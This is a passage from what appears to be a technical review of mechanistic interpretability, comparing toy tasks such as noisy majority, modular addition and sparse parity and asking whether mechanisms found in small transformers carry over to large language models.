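These counts rest on a strict definition of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and method of simplification but propose either different algorithms or different locations for the same algorithm. Explanations that differ only in location may reflect redundancy. In the noisy majority run with seven good heads, each of the 127 non-empty groups of those heads would separate the test strings well, but we wouldn't normally call them 127 rival explanations. If a circuit had to give the right answers with all other heads set to zero, only the full set of 16 heads would qualify.

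XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise the researchers added, so an explanation has little behavior to account for. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four. But the problem persisted in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s and 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

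Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that makes this possible. They suggest stricter criteria for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses, such as accounting for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because one extra node is a weak reason to reject a quite different algorithm.

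### Matching an algorithm to a network

The intervention tests of Méloux and colleagues come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability and a way to avoid "just-so" stories. To test an explanation, researchers run the network on two inputs, take the activations thought to hold one intermediate result in the second run, and copy them into the first. They then check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

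Since a result may be spread over many neurons, researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activations so that the result occupies its own set of numbers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. Their theorem has five premises:

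- There are at most countably many inputs, as with finite strings.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

If activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and select activations that produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

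The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. Complicated maps aligned a simple algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models, while linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training.

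That difference supports the usual reply of allowing only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues respond that some networks store information non-linearly, and that researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. A linear limit also isn't a complete safeguard in noisy majority, because a linear classifier can read many random heads.

A stronger reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the learned map failed. Sutter and colleagues compare the perfect map in their theorem to extreme overfitting, and conclude that generalisation should be crucial to such tests.

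The theorem's second premise also fails for noisy majority at the equals sign, because strings with the same counts produce the same head outputs there. No map, however complicated, could recover the running count after the tenth digit from those outputs. A complicated map might still fit several algorithms that use only the total counts.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose checking every step of an explanation as well as the final answer. An analyst must supply one function that translates activations into the explanation's terms and another that translates back. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms, each with at most a small error rate on a chosen distribution of inputs:

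1. After any number of steps, the network's translated activations match the result of running the explanation from the start.
2. Each step of the explanation, starting from the network's own translated activations, gives the network's next result.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to some point with the explanation's steps does not change the answer.
4. Replacing any single step does not change the answer.

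The first and third axioms catch errors that build up across steps. If ten steps are each wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 20 per cent, even though each step looks sound on its own.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer trained on 2-SAT. The model reads a formula with ten clauses, such as "x or not y", and at most five variables. It decides whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses. In their interpretation, the first block of the transformer parses the formula into clauses, and the second evaluates it under the possible assignments, at most 32. They used attention patterns to interpret the first block and fitted decision trees to interpret the second. They report that the interpretation satisfies the axioms.

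Whether an explanation satisfies the four axioms depends on how finely the analyst divides the network. Suppose we explain a majority model by saying that the heads compute which digit leads and the output layer produces the answer. We could use a linear classifier to read the leading digit from the head outputs, and the average head outputs for each answer to translate that digit back into head outputs. If the model is accurate, this explanation would satisfy all four axioms, although it leaves out how the heads compute the leading digit.

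The choice of inputs also matters. The faulty rule with a 51 per cent threshold agrees with the true rule on 98.5 per cent of strings from the noisy majority training ranges. If we allowed an explanation to be wrong on 2 per cent of these strings, we could accept either rule as an explanation of a perfect model. Palumbo and colleagues present their axioms as necessary, but say they may not be sufficient in every case.

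### Proofs from explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 one-head transformers, each from a different seed, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All the models worked in much the same way. The attention a number received grew by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in its value, so the head attended mostly to the largest number and copied it. Training may still lead to the same mechanism every time, even when many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

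A proof may use this explanation to avoid checking every input, but it must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies, including these three:

| Proof strategy | Proved accuracy, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check all inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Separate the model's parts and check simplified sequences | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
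| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its bound is much weaker because the explanation does not match the weights exactly.

An explanation can be correct even if the bound proved from it is weak. Small, apparently random deviations in different parts of a model may largely cancel in practice, but a proof must cover the worst combination unless someone can show that it never happens. Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of such deviations as a key obstacle to short proofs. They also found that explanations closer to the model's actual workings gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes these proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and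 the simplicity of an explanation.

One-head majority models allow an extremely short proof. The sign of a linear expression in the three digit counts determines the answer. If such an expression is positive at every corner of a region with flat sides, it is positive everywhere inside. The combinations with up to 200 of each digit form two such regions, one for each answer, with these corners:

| Correct answer | Corners, as number of 1s and number of 0s |
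|---|---|
| More 1s | 1 and 0; 200 and 0; 200 and 199 |
| Not more 1s | 0 and 0; 0 and 200; 200 and 200 |

Testing each pair once without 2s and once with 200 of them takes 12 strings. Apart from rounding errors, a model that answers all 12 correctly is right on all 8.1 million combinations, and therefore on more than 10²⁸⁰ strings. The proof would apply to the single-head models that Fraknói obtained by halving. It doesn't work with 16 heads, because each head has its own divisor and the combined expression is no longer linear.

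### A network that had not learned its rule

An explanation of a network may not reveal the rule that generated its training data. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, published a trained one-layer transformer as a puzzle. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs one of two labels. He asked people to find the function that generated the labels and explain how the network worked.

Two researchers explained most of the mechanism but did not find the function. The network labelled 98.6 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly. When they replaced its varying attention with constant averages, it still labelled 92.7 per cent correctly, so they studied this simpler version. In it, each input number adds a learned amount to each of two totals. The feed-forward layer outputs one label if both totals pass their thresholds, and the other label if not.

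The researchers tested their explanation by replacing activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implied that the swap should make no difference. Even with all these swaps made at once, the full network kept about 94 per cent of its performance.

The researchers concluded that the network had memorised, in compressed form, the shapes that the labels form on a grid of number pairs, and had filled in the gaps between training examples. They argued that recovering the original function from the weights would be intractable because the weights contain no formula. The swaps are good evidence for the two thresholds, but the claim that there is no formula is less certain because the researchers left the varying attention largely unexplained and considered it mostly noise.

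Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He agreed that the missing function was not a failure of mechanistic interpretability in general, but still considered it a limitation, particularly for anyone hoping to learn new facts about the world from a network's weights. He also wanted to know why the errors clustered near curved boundaries between the labels.

A majority model with its threshold at 51 per cent would pose the same problem on a smaller scale. An analyst who reported that "it computes the majority" would be describing the task instead of the model, because a correct explanation would include the faulty threshold.

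### When do two descriptions name the same algorithm?

Whether two descriptions name the same algorithm depends on which differences we count. Méloux and colleagues ignore relabelling, such as swapping 0 and 1 in an intermediate result, but count a change of location. For majority, we can compare three descriptions that give the same answer on every string with at least one 0 or 1:

- Compare the share of 1s, n₁/(n₀ + n₁), with one half.
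- Compare the lopsided share in Fraknói's hand-built model, e × n₁/(n₀ + e × n₁), with 0.731.
- Compare the difference n₁ − n₀ with zero.

We can calculate either share from the other, so they carry the same information. They differ in how much attention each digit gets and in the scale of the result. The difference n₁ − n₀ carries different information. Three 1s and two 0s have the same share as thirty 1s and twenty 0s, but the differences are 1 and 10.

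An intervention could therefore distinguish a model that uses the share of 1s from one that uses the difference between the counts of 1s and 0s. If the model uses the share, lowering it by 0.02 would reverse the answer both for 51 1s and 49 0s and for 510 1s and 490 0s. If it uses the difference, lowering it by 5 would reverse only the first answer.

The claim that a model "has learned the majority algorithm" is thus too vague to test until we choose a level of description:

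| Level | Testable claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The model is right at every margin with up to 200 of each digit | Run every combination of counts |
| Intermediate result | The output layer receives a share, not a difference | Shift the head outputs by a fixed amount and compare short strings with long ones |
| Weights of a one-head model | A 1 and a 0 cancel, and a 2 has no effect | Multiply each digit's attention by its push |

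A model could pass the first test and fail the third, because small imbalances in the weights may cause errors only on strings longer than those tested.

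## How does noisy majority compare with other toy tasks?

Noisy majority is easier to inspect than most other toy tasks in this field, but it also requires less of a model. The symbols show which digits count, the order of the digits doesn't matter, and most of the computation is a single weighted average. Researchers use other tasks to study how a model learns which inputs are relevant, or how it carries out several steps in a row.

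A programmer could write the correct rule for each of these tasks in a few lines of code. The tasks differ in how many mechanisms can carry out the rule, which shortcuts are available, how reliably small models learn the task, and whether anyone can check which mechanism a trained model uses.

### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, a model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out from a transformer's weights how it added numbers with a modulus of 113. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), call this method the Clock algorithm. With a modulus of 12, it computes 10 + 3 as follows:

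1. It places the numbers on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).
2. It adds the two angles with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30 degrees.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and the result. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

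The correct answer leads by only 0.13, so networks add up the scores from several circles with different spacings. If a second circle places consecutive numbers 150 degrees apart, 12 and 2 score −0.87 on it, which cancels their score on the first. The correct answer then totals 2, and the next highest are 3 and 11, with 1 each.

The second step multiplies a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies weights that depend on one token by values from another. To see what happens without this ability, Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a modulus of 59 and fixed the attention weights so that every token got the same weight.

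These networks still learned to add, using what the researchers call the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15 degrees. The midpoint for 12 + 1 lies in the same direction, and the midpoint for 5 + 8 lies directly opposite, at 195 degrees. All pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, and each sum has its own line. The feed-forward layer determines which line the midpoint is on using only absolute values, which are easy for such a layer to compute.

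The method fails when the two inputs are opposite on the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which has no direction. Even for 10 + 3, the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, compared with 0.97 for 12 + 1, so the signal is much weaker. Using several circles compensates, since inputs that are opposite on one can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a trained Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

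This weakness also helps researchers distinguish the two algorithms, because the score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs in Pizza but not in Clock. On a scale from 0 (strong dependence) to 1 (none), the result was 0.17 for a typical network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a sharp switch from one pattern to the other. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. All the networks in this comparison were perfect on the validation data, so researchers could not have told the algorithms apart from the networks' answers alone.

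Many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that formed clean circles. Some others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Two algorithms or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later gave a single description of both methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares what networks learn to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13.

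This exact method doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks instead use groups of numbers that lie close together on a circle, rather than numbers with equal remainders. In the clock example, the group around the correct answer is 12, 1 and 2 on the first circle and 8, 1 and 6 on the second, so only 1 is in both groups.

The number of circles a network needs grows slowly with the modulus. According to the formula of McCracken and colleagues, five randomly chosen circles are enough to give the correct answer a lead of at least a tenth of its own score, with 90 per cent probability, when the modulus is 59. Eleven are enough when it is 59,000. In experiments with many moduli, the number of circles also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

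The researchers tested the description by replacing each neuron's inputs with simple waves fitted to them. Most of the networks stayed fully accurate, including feed-forward networks and transformers with up to four layers. The later layers of transformers also needed a second kind of wave.

This template doesn't specify how a network computes its waves, so the Clock and the Pizza could both be versions of it. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that one programmer might implement with a queue and another with a linked list. The two accounts are therefore compatible, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail.

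Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock and Pizza models, grouped the neurons by circle and examined the inputs to each group. These inputs should form a ring under the Clock algorithm, because only the sum of the angles is left, and a filled disc under averaging. Both models showed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. The neurons of the supposed Clock model also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, as in the Pizza.

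A theorem supports this. If every neuron responds to a sum of two waves, one for each input, and shifts both waves by the same amount, the inputs to the neurons form a disc. If the two shifts are independent, the inputs to the neurons form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They cannot form a ring under either condition.

These findings are good evidence that at least one network labeled a "Clock" was mislabeled. They don't by themselves explain why the outputs of the two networks depend so differently on the distance between the inputs. Two networks can feed the same shape into their neurons and still process it differently afterwards. The two unifying papers also share five authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

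Modular addition also has an obvious shortcut, memorising the training sums. Fraknói recounts that Nanda and colleagues' network memorised them first and became accurate on unseen sums only much later, a delay known as grokking. The delay depended on a small training set and on weight decay. Doshi and colleagues could separate the rule from memorised wrong answers because the regular waves are easy to recognise in the weights. But when the modulus is fixed, the inputs can't get longer, so the task can't test length generalisation as majority can.

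Fraknói studied modular addition himself before he turned to noisy majority, which he considered simpler. He trained transformers to add three-digit numbers modulo 1,000. The number embeddings formed a pattern in some architectures but not in others. One common pattern, a grid that matched the decimal digits, was already present before training, so a pattern in the embeddings is weak evidence that a network has learned anything.

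### Searching for hidden digits

In sparse parity, the answer is the parity of a few digits in a longer string, and the model must find out which ones. With four relevant digits among 40, there are 91,390 possible sets. The difficulty lies in searching for the right set. Little data is needed to identify it, because a wrong set has only about a one in a billion chance of matching 30 random examples.

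In sparse parity, finding only some of the relevant digits doesn't improve a model's accuracy. A model that has found three of the four will still be right only half the time, because the fourth is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it reverses the answer. In a sparse majority, a model can find the relevant digits one by one. The number of possible sets of relevant digits also grows very quickly, reaching about 17 trillion for ten digits among 100.

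Training can nevertheless make progress long before accuracy improves. Take a simplified model whose output is the correct answer, coded as +1 or −1, multiplied by four numbers that represent how strongly it responds to each relevant digit:

| Strength of each response | Output, as a share of the correct value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.984 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
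| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

As the strengths triple from 0.1 to 0.3, the error falls by less than 2 per cent. Most of the improvement comes at the end, so anyone watching only the loss would see a long plateau and then a sudden drop.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues found such plateaus in real networks. Their theoretical analysis suggests that training gradually amplifies a small but consistent difference in the gradient between relevant and irrelevant digits, rather than searching at random until it finds the right ones. Researchers can see this progress only if they measure something other than loss or accuracy.

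Once a model has learned sparse parity, it is easy to check which digits it uses, because flipping a digit should change the answer if and only if that digit is relevant. This test doesn't show how the network combines the digits. Sparse parity is therefore better suited to studying how training finds a rule than how the finished network applies it.

### Keeping track of shuffled objects

State tracking requires a model to follow something that changes step by step. The usual test is to compose permutations, which means working out the order of some objects after a series of shuffles. The result depends on which shuffle comes first. If we start with A B C, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives B C A, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. A single attention layer without positional information, like the one in the noisy majority models, would give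 the same answer for both sequences of swaps.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, using language models they trained from scratch or fine-tuned. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms.

The first is an associative scan, which combines neighbouring shuffles into larger ones. Eight shuffles become four, then two, then one, so the scan takes three rounds instead of the eight a step-by-step method would need. This is close to the shallow solutions that Liu and colleagues had constructed in theory for automata.

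In the second mechanism, the model first works out whether the shuffles amount to an even or an odd number of swaps. This doesn't depend on the order of the shuffles, so the model can find it by counting. With five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements. The model then uses a scan to choose among the rest.

Models with the first mechanism tended to learn faster and generalise better. One plausible reason is that the second mechanism relies on parity, which transformers often fail to extend to longer inputs. Li and colleagues could steer a model towards either mechanism by first training it on a task that encouraged or discouraged using parity.

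The even-or-odd property would be a poor shortcut on its own, since a model that knew nothing else would pick the right arrangement of five objects only once in 60 attempts, but it is much more useful as part of a larger method. Asking whether a model has learned an algorithm or a shortcut is too crude for this task, because one mechanism combines a heuristic with a sound procedure. Noisy majority can't show such a combination across steps, because its models have only one layer.

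### Models that come with an answer key

When Zsámboki and colleagues identified the good heads of a trained majority model, they had no independent record of which heads did the counting. If another method had chosen different heads, nobody could have checked which choice was right. To evaluate an interpretability method, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool built for this purpose. It translates programs in RASP, the language of transformer-like operations, directly into transformer weights. One example program computes the share of earlier tokens that are an x, which is almost what a majority head computes. A model's RASP program specifies what every part of the model does, so researchers can count the parts that a method correctly identifies, misses or wrongly includes.

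Unlike trained models, however, compiled models have sparse weights and store each intermediate result separately. A trained network often spreads a result over many neurons. A method could succeed on compiled models because of these properties and fail on trained ones.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap with *InterpBench*, a collection of transformers that they trained to follow a chosen mechanism. During training, they swapped activations between inputs, as in tests of causal abstraction, and adjusted the weights so that the network's answers matched the chosen algorithm's. They also swapped activations outside the mechanism and trained the answer to stay the same. The resulting weights look more like an ordinary network's, but the researchers still know which parts should matter.

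Even with this answer key, training ensures only that the intended explanation passes the swap tests, not that every other explanation fails them. As Méloux and colleagues found with XOR, one network can have many explanations that pass. A method that found a different but valid explanation would score unfairly low.

The same approach would work for noisy majority. Researchers could place one of the hand-built counting heads among 15 random heads, set the output layer to use only the counting head, and test whether each measure identifies it. Separation accuracy would probably do badly, since many random heads also score well on it. The experiment would show how often each measure picks a head that contains the answer but doesn't supply it to the output layer.

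### Small models that remain unexplained

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks that perform simple tasks, as a challenge to interpretability researchers. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has focused on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest.

ARC's strict standard for an explanation is that it must yield an estimate of the model's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the model on a sample of inputs. The estimate should be at least as precise as sampling for the same amount of computation. For a full understanding, ARC also counts the "surprise" in an explanation, which is the number of yes-or-no facts about the weights that had to be checked and could have turned out differently. Each fact counts as one bit, and the total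 should not exceed the number of bits of selection that training used to produce the model.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not understood |

For the smallest model, ARC divided the possible inputs into a few regions and checked the comparison the network makes in each. The checks came to about 40 bits and predicted the error rate almost exactly. The same approach is impractical for the largest of the three models, which applies its weights ten times in a row, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

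ARC did identify the role of five of that model's 16 neurons. Together they track the largest number so far, both overall and with one of the last three numbers left out. Comparing these maximums can identify the two largest numbers. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out 9 lowers the maximum to 7, so 9 is the largest and 7 the second-largest. ARC built a larger network by hand on this principle, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy.

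Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections and remain unexplained. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network and did not work out how the approximations in its explanation affect the final answer, so it had no estimate of the model's accuracy that could compete with sampling.

A majority model with one head passes the efficiency test easily, since 12 test strings are enough to prove it correct across a range of counts. The test is harder for the 16-head model. The weighted average of head accuracies that Zsámboki and colleagues calculated is well below the best models' accuracy, so it would be a poor estimate by ARC's standard.

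Other methods use a weaker standard for explanations than ARC does. Huang and colleagues recovered a histogram program from a one-head model of plain majority. The program discards the markers and gives the more common digit the higher score, and it reproduced the model's answers with a measured accuracy of 100 per cent. The team could check the program by comparing its outputs with the model's, whereas ARC wants the accuracy to follow from the explanation itself.

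### Choosing a task

Noisy majority is useful for studying whether a model compares two counts, how precisely it places the boundary between answers, and whether its heads duplicate each other. Correct solutions can have different attention weights, but in a one-head model researchers can verify a solution from a few products of attention and value.

The same simplicity limits what it can show. A model doesn't have to search for the relevant digits, keep track of their order or pass an intermediate result to a later step, so success on noisy majority is little evidence of how transformers perform multi-step computation. The histogram task adds exact counts, and bracket languages add nested structure, although Wen and colleagues showed that very different attention patterns can solve the latter. The main alternatives compare as follows:

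| Task or model set | Known correct mechanisms | Available shortcut | Do small models learn it? | Can researchers check the mechanism? | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy majority | Many weightings of one proportion | A fixed count or a misplaced threshold | Above 98% almost always with 16 heads, but perfect only a third of the time | Yes with one head, partly with 16 | Does a model compare counts, and do its heads duplicate each other? |
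| Modular addition | Pizza and, disputedly, Clock | Memorised sums | Yes, sometimes after a long delay | Largely, from the waves in the weights | When do two networks use the same algorithm? |
| Sparse parity | One hidden set of digits, combined in various ways | Memorised strings | Often not, especially with many relevant digits | The set of digits, by flipping them | How does training find the relevant inputs? |
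| Composing permutations | Two | Even or odd number of swaps, which only narrows the choice | Yes, in the language models tested | Partly, by examining successive layers | How does a model combine steps whose order matters? |
| Second-largest number (AlgZoo) | Hand-built solutions, only partly matched to trained models | Not reported | 95% to nearly 100% | Up to 32 parameters so far | How complete is an explanation? |
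| Tracr and InterpBench | One chosen in advance for each model | None intended | Researchers build the mechanism in or train the model to follow it | Yes, against the chosen mechanism | Does an interpretability method find the right parts? |

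## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

Large language models share some operations with small counting models, such as averaging over many tokens and applying a threshold, but combine them differently. They often count badly when they answer directly but do much better when they write out intermediate steps, which a one-layer majority model can't do.

The inference at issue starts from a tiny model trained on a single task. Researchers establish that it uses a certain mechanism, then suppose that a large model trained on text handles the same task in the same way. At least five differences could break this inference:

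| | Noisy majority models | Large language models | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | One attention layer | Many layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), each with a feed-forward network | A later layer can overwrite an earlier count |
| Position | No information about order | Information about order | A digit can count for more at the end of a string |
| Tokenisation | One token per digit | Often several characters per token | Llama 3 8B receives 101 as a single token, not as three digits |
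| Training data | One task | Text of every kind | Habits from other text can interfere with counting |
| Written steps | None | Optional reasoning before the answer | Many small steps can replace a single average |

### Counting brackets by averaging

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe the closest analogue of a majority head in a model trained on realistic data. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 small tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

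In one task, the model must close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding of each opening bracket carries a signal that marks it as an opening bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every token. Its output is the average of this signal, which is proportional to the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth.
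3. A head in layer 4 applies a threshold. If the average is low, nearly all of this head's attention goes to a "sink" that contributes nothing. If the average is high, attention leaves the sink and the head raises the score of the double bracket.

A majority head also averages, and the output layer then applies a threshold. But majority compares two counts from the same string, so the length cancels, while the bracket circuit divides one count by the length and compares the result with a fixed threshold. If that threshold is 0.08, a nested list with two opening brackets among 20 tokens has an average of 0.10, and the model closes it correctly. With the same two brackets among 40 tokens, the average is 0.05 and the model closes only one bracket.

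Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit, which is a shortcut in the terms used here, and then found it in the full model. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average, and adding such a comment made the model close a flat list with a double bracket.

Long lists also misled ordinary dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the weakness doesn't come from sparsity. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because any depth signal that fades with length would cause the same error. The researchers say they are "reasonably confident" in their account of the circuit, from which they removed some redundant parts by hand. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way.

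### Tracking the length of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study by Anthropic, examines counting in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will break. In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", followed by a full stop. The word, the full stop and the space before them need ten characters, but only eight are left, so the model should predict a line break.

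The researchers describe four stages:

1. Heads in the first layer estimate how many characters have passed since the last line break. Each head attends to that line break for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. In effect, it multiplies a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads cover different stretches of the line, and their sum gives the count. Heads in the second layer refine it.
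2. The model stores the count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. A single number would have to grow very large to keep 150 different counts clearly apart.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the count with the line width, which has a similar curve. Their query and key matrices rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.
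4. The space left and the length of the likely next word lie in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers replaced the activity typical of 42 characters with that typical of another count, the prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string @@, which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted @@ into ordinary prose, it drew these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect.

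As in noisy majority, this mechanism starts with attention gathering evidence from many tokens and ends with a linear boundary that determines the answer. In between, each head in Haiku covers part of the range and no single head would be enough, whereas most of the good heads in noisy majority duplicate one another.

Results from a second model offer partial support. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an ideal helix accounts for 69 per cent of the variation in the average character-count activity in Llama-3.1-8B, and for 73 per cent after further training on line breaks. The two models thus seem to store the count in a similar shape, but this doesn't establish that Llama has the same boundary heads.

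### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Arithmetic is the best-known task that large models don't seem to solve with one tidy procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer.

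Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. If the correct answer were 158 and another neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would be raised by both. With enough such neurons, 158 gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one heuristic.

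To test whether the model relies on these heuristics, the researchers switched neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics matched the prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they examined, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

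The result may depend on tokenisation. All four models treat numbers up to some limit as single tokens, which rules out the column-by-column method that children learn. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently. They also chose the categories of heuristic themselves and counted a neuron as a match if its pattern overlapped enough with a category.

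*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) disputes this picture, arguing that three language models add using the Clock algorithm, first described in small networks trained on modular addition. On this account, the model places each number on a helix, a curve that combines circles with a straight line. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

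A helix for the sum is evidence of what the model stores, but not of how the model computed the sum. The paper leaves open what individual components do, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues doubt that even the original small networks used the Clock. The two accounts may also overlap, because a neuron that reads one circle of the helix would respond to sums at regular intervals, and Nikankin and colleagues could classify that response as a heuristic. They accept that such wave-like features contribute to addition, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

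### Direct answers and written steps

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave seven open models a task close to noisy majority. The model receives one letter per conversation turn and must say which of two target letters occurred more often, ignoring all other letters. In the standard condition, all 40 letters are targets, and one target appears about 22 times and the other about 18.

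The researchers estimated how strongly the letter at each position influenced the answer. The correct rule gives every position the same weight, but direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters, with a small extra influence from the first. The models were also scored on the probability they gave to the correct answer. On average, they scored about the same as a model that always answers 50–50, and in most conditions they scored worse. They could still have been right more than half the time, because this measure penalises confident errors heavily. A model that is right 65 per cent of the time but always 90 per cent confident would score worse than 50–50.

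When the models reasoned in writing first, the weights became nearly equal. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote down counts, and the final answer depended partly on those counts. The more letters there were, the longer the reasoning was. When the models answered directly and were told after each answer whether it was right, their answers became more confident and less accurate over ten games in one conversation.

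Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found a similar contrast when models had to count records scattered through a long text. When models answered directly on texts of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across 12 groups of open models was 100 per cent with three records, 30 per cent with ten and zero with twenty. The next table shows how often counts were exact with five records, over 30 texts.

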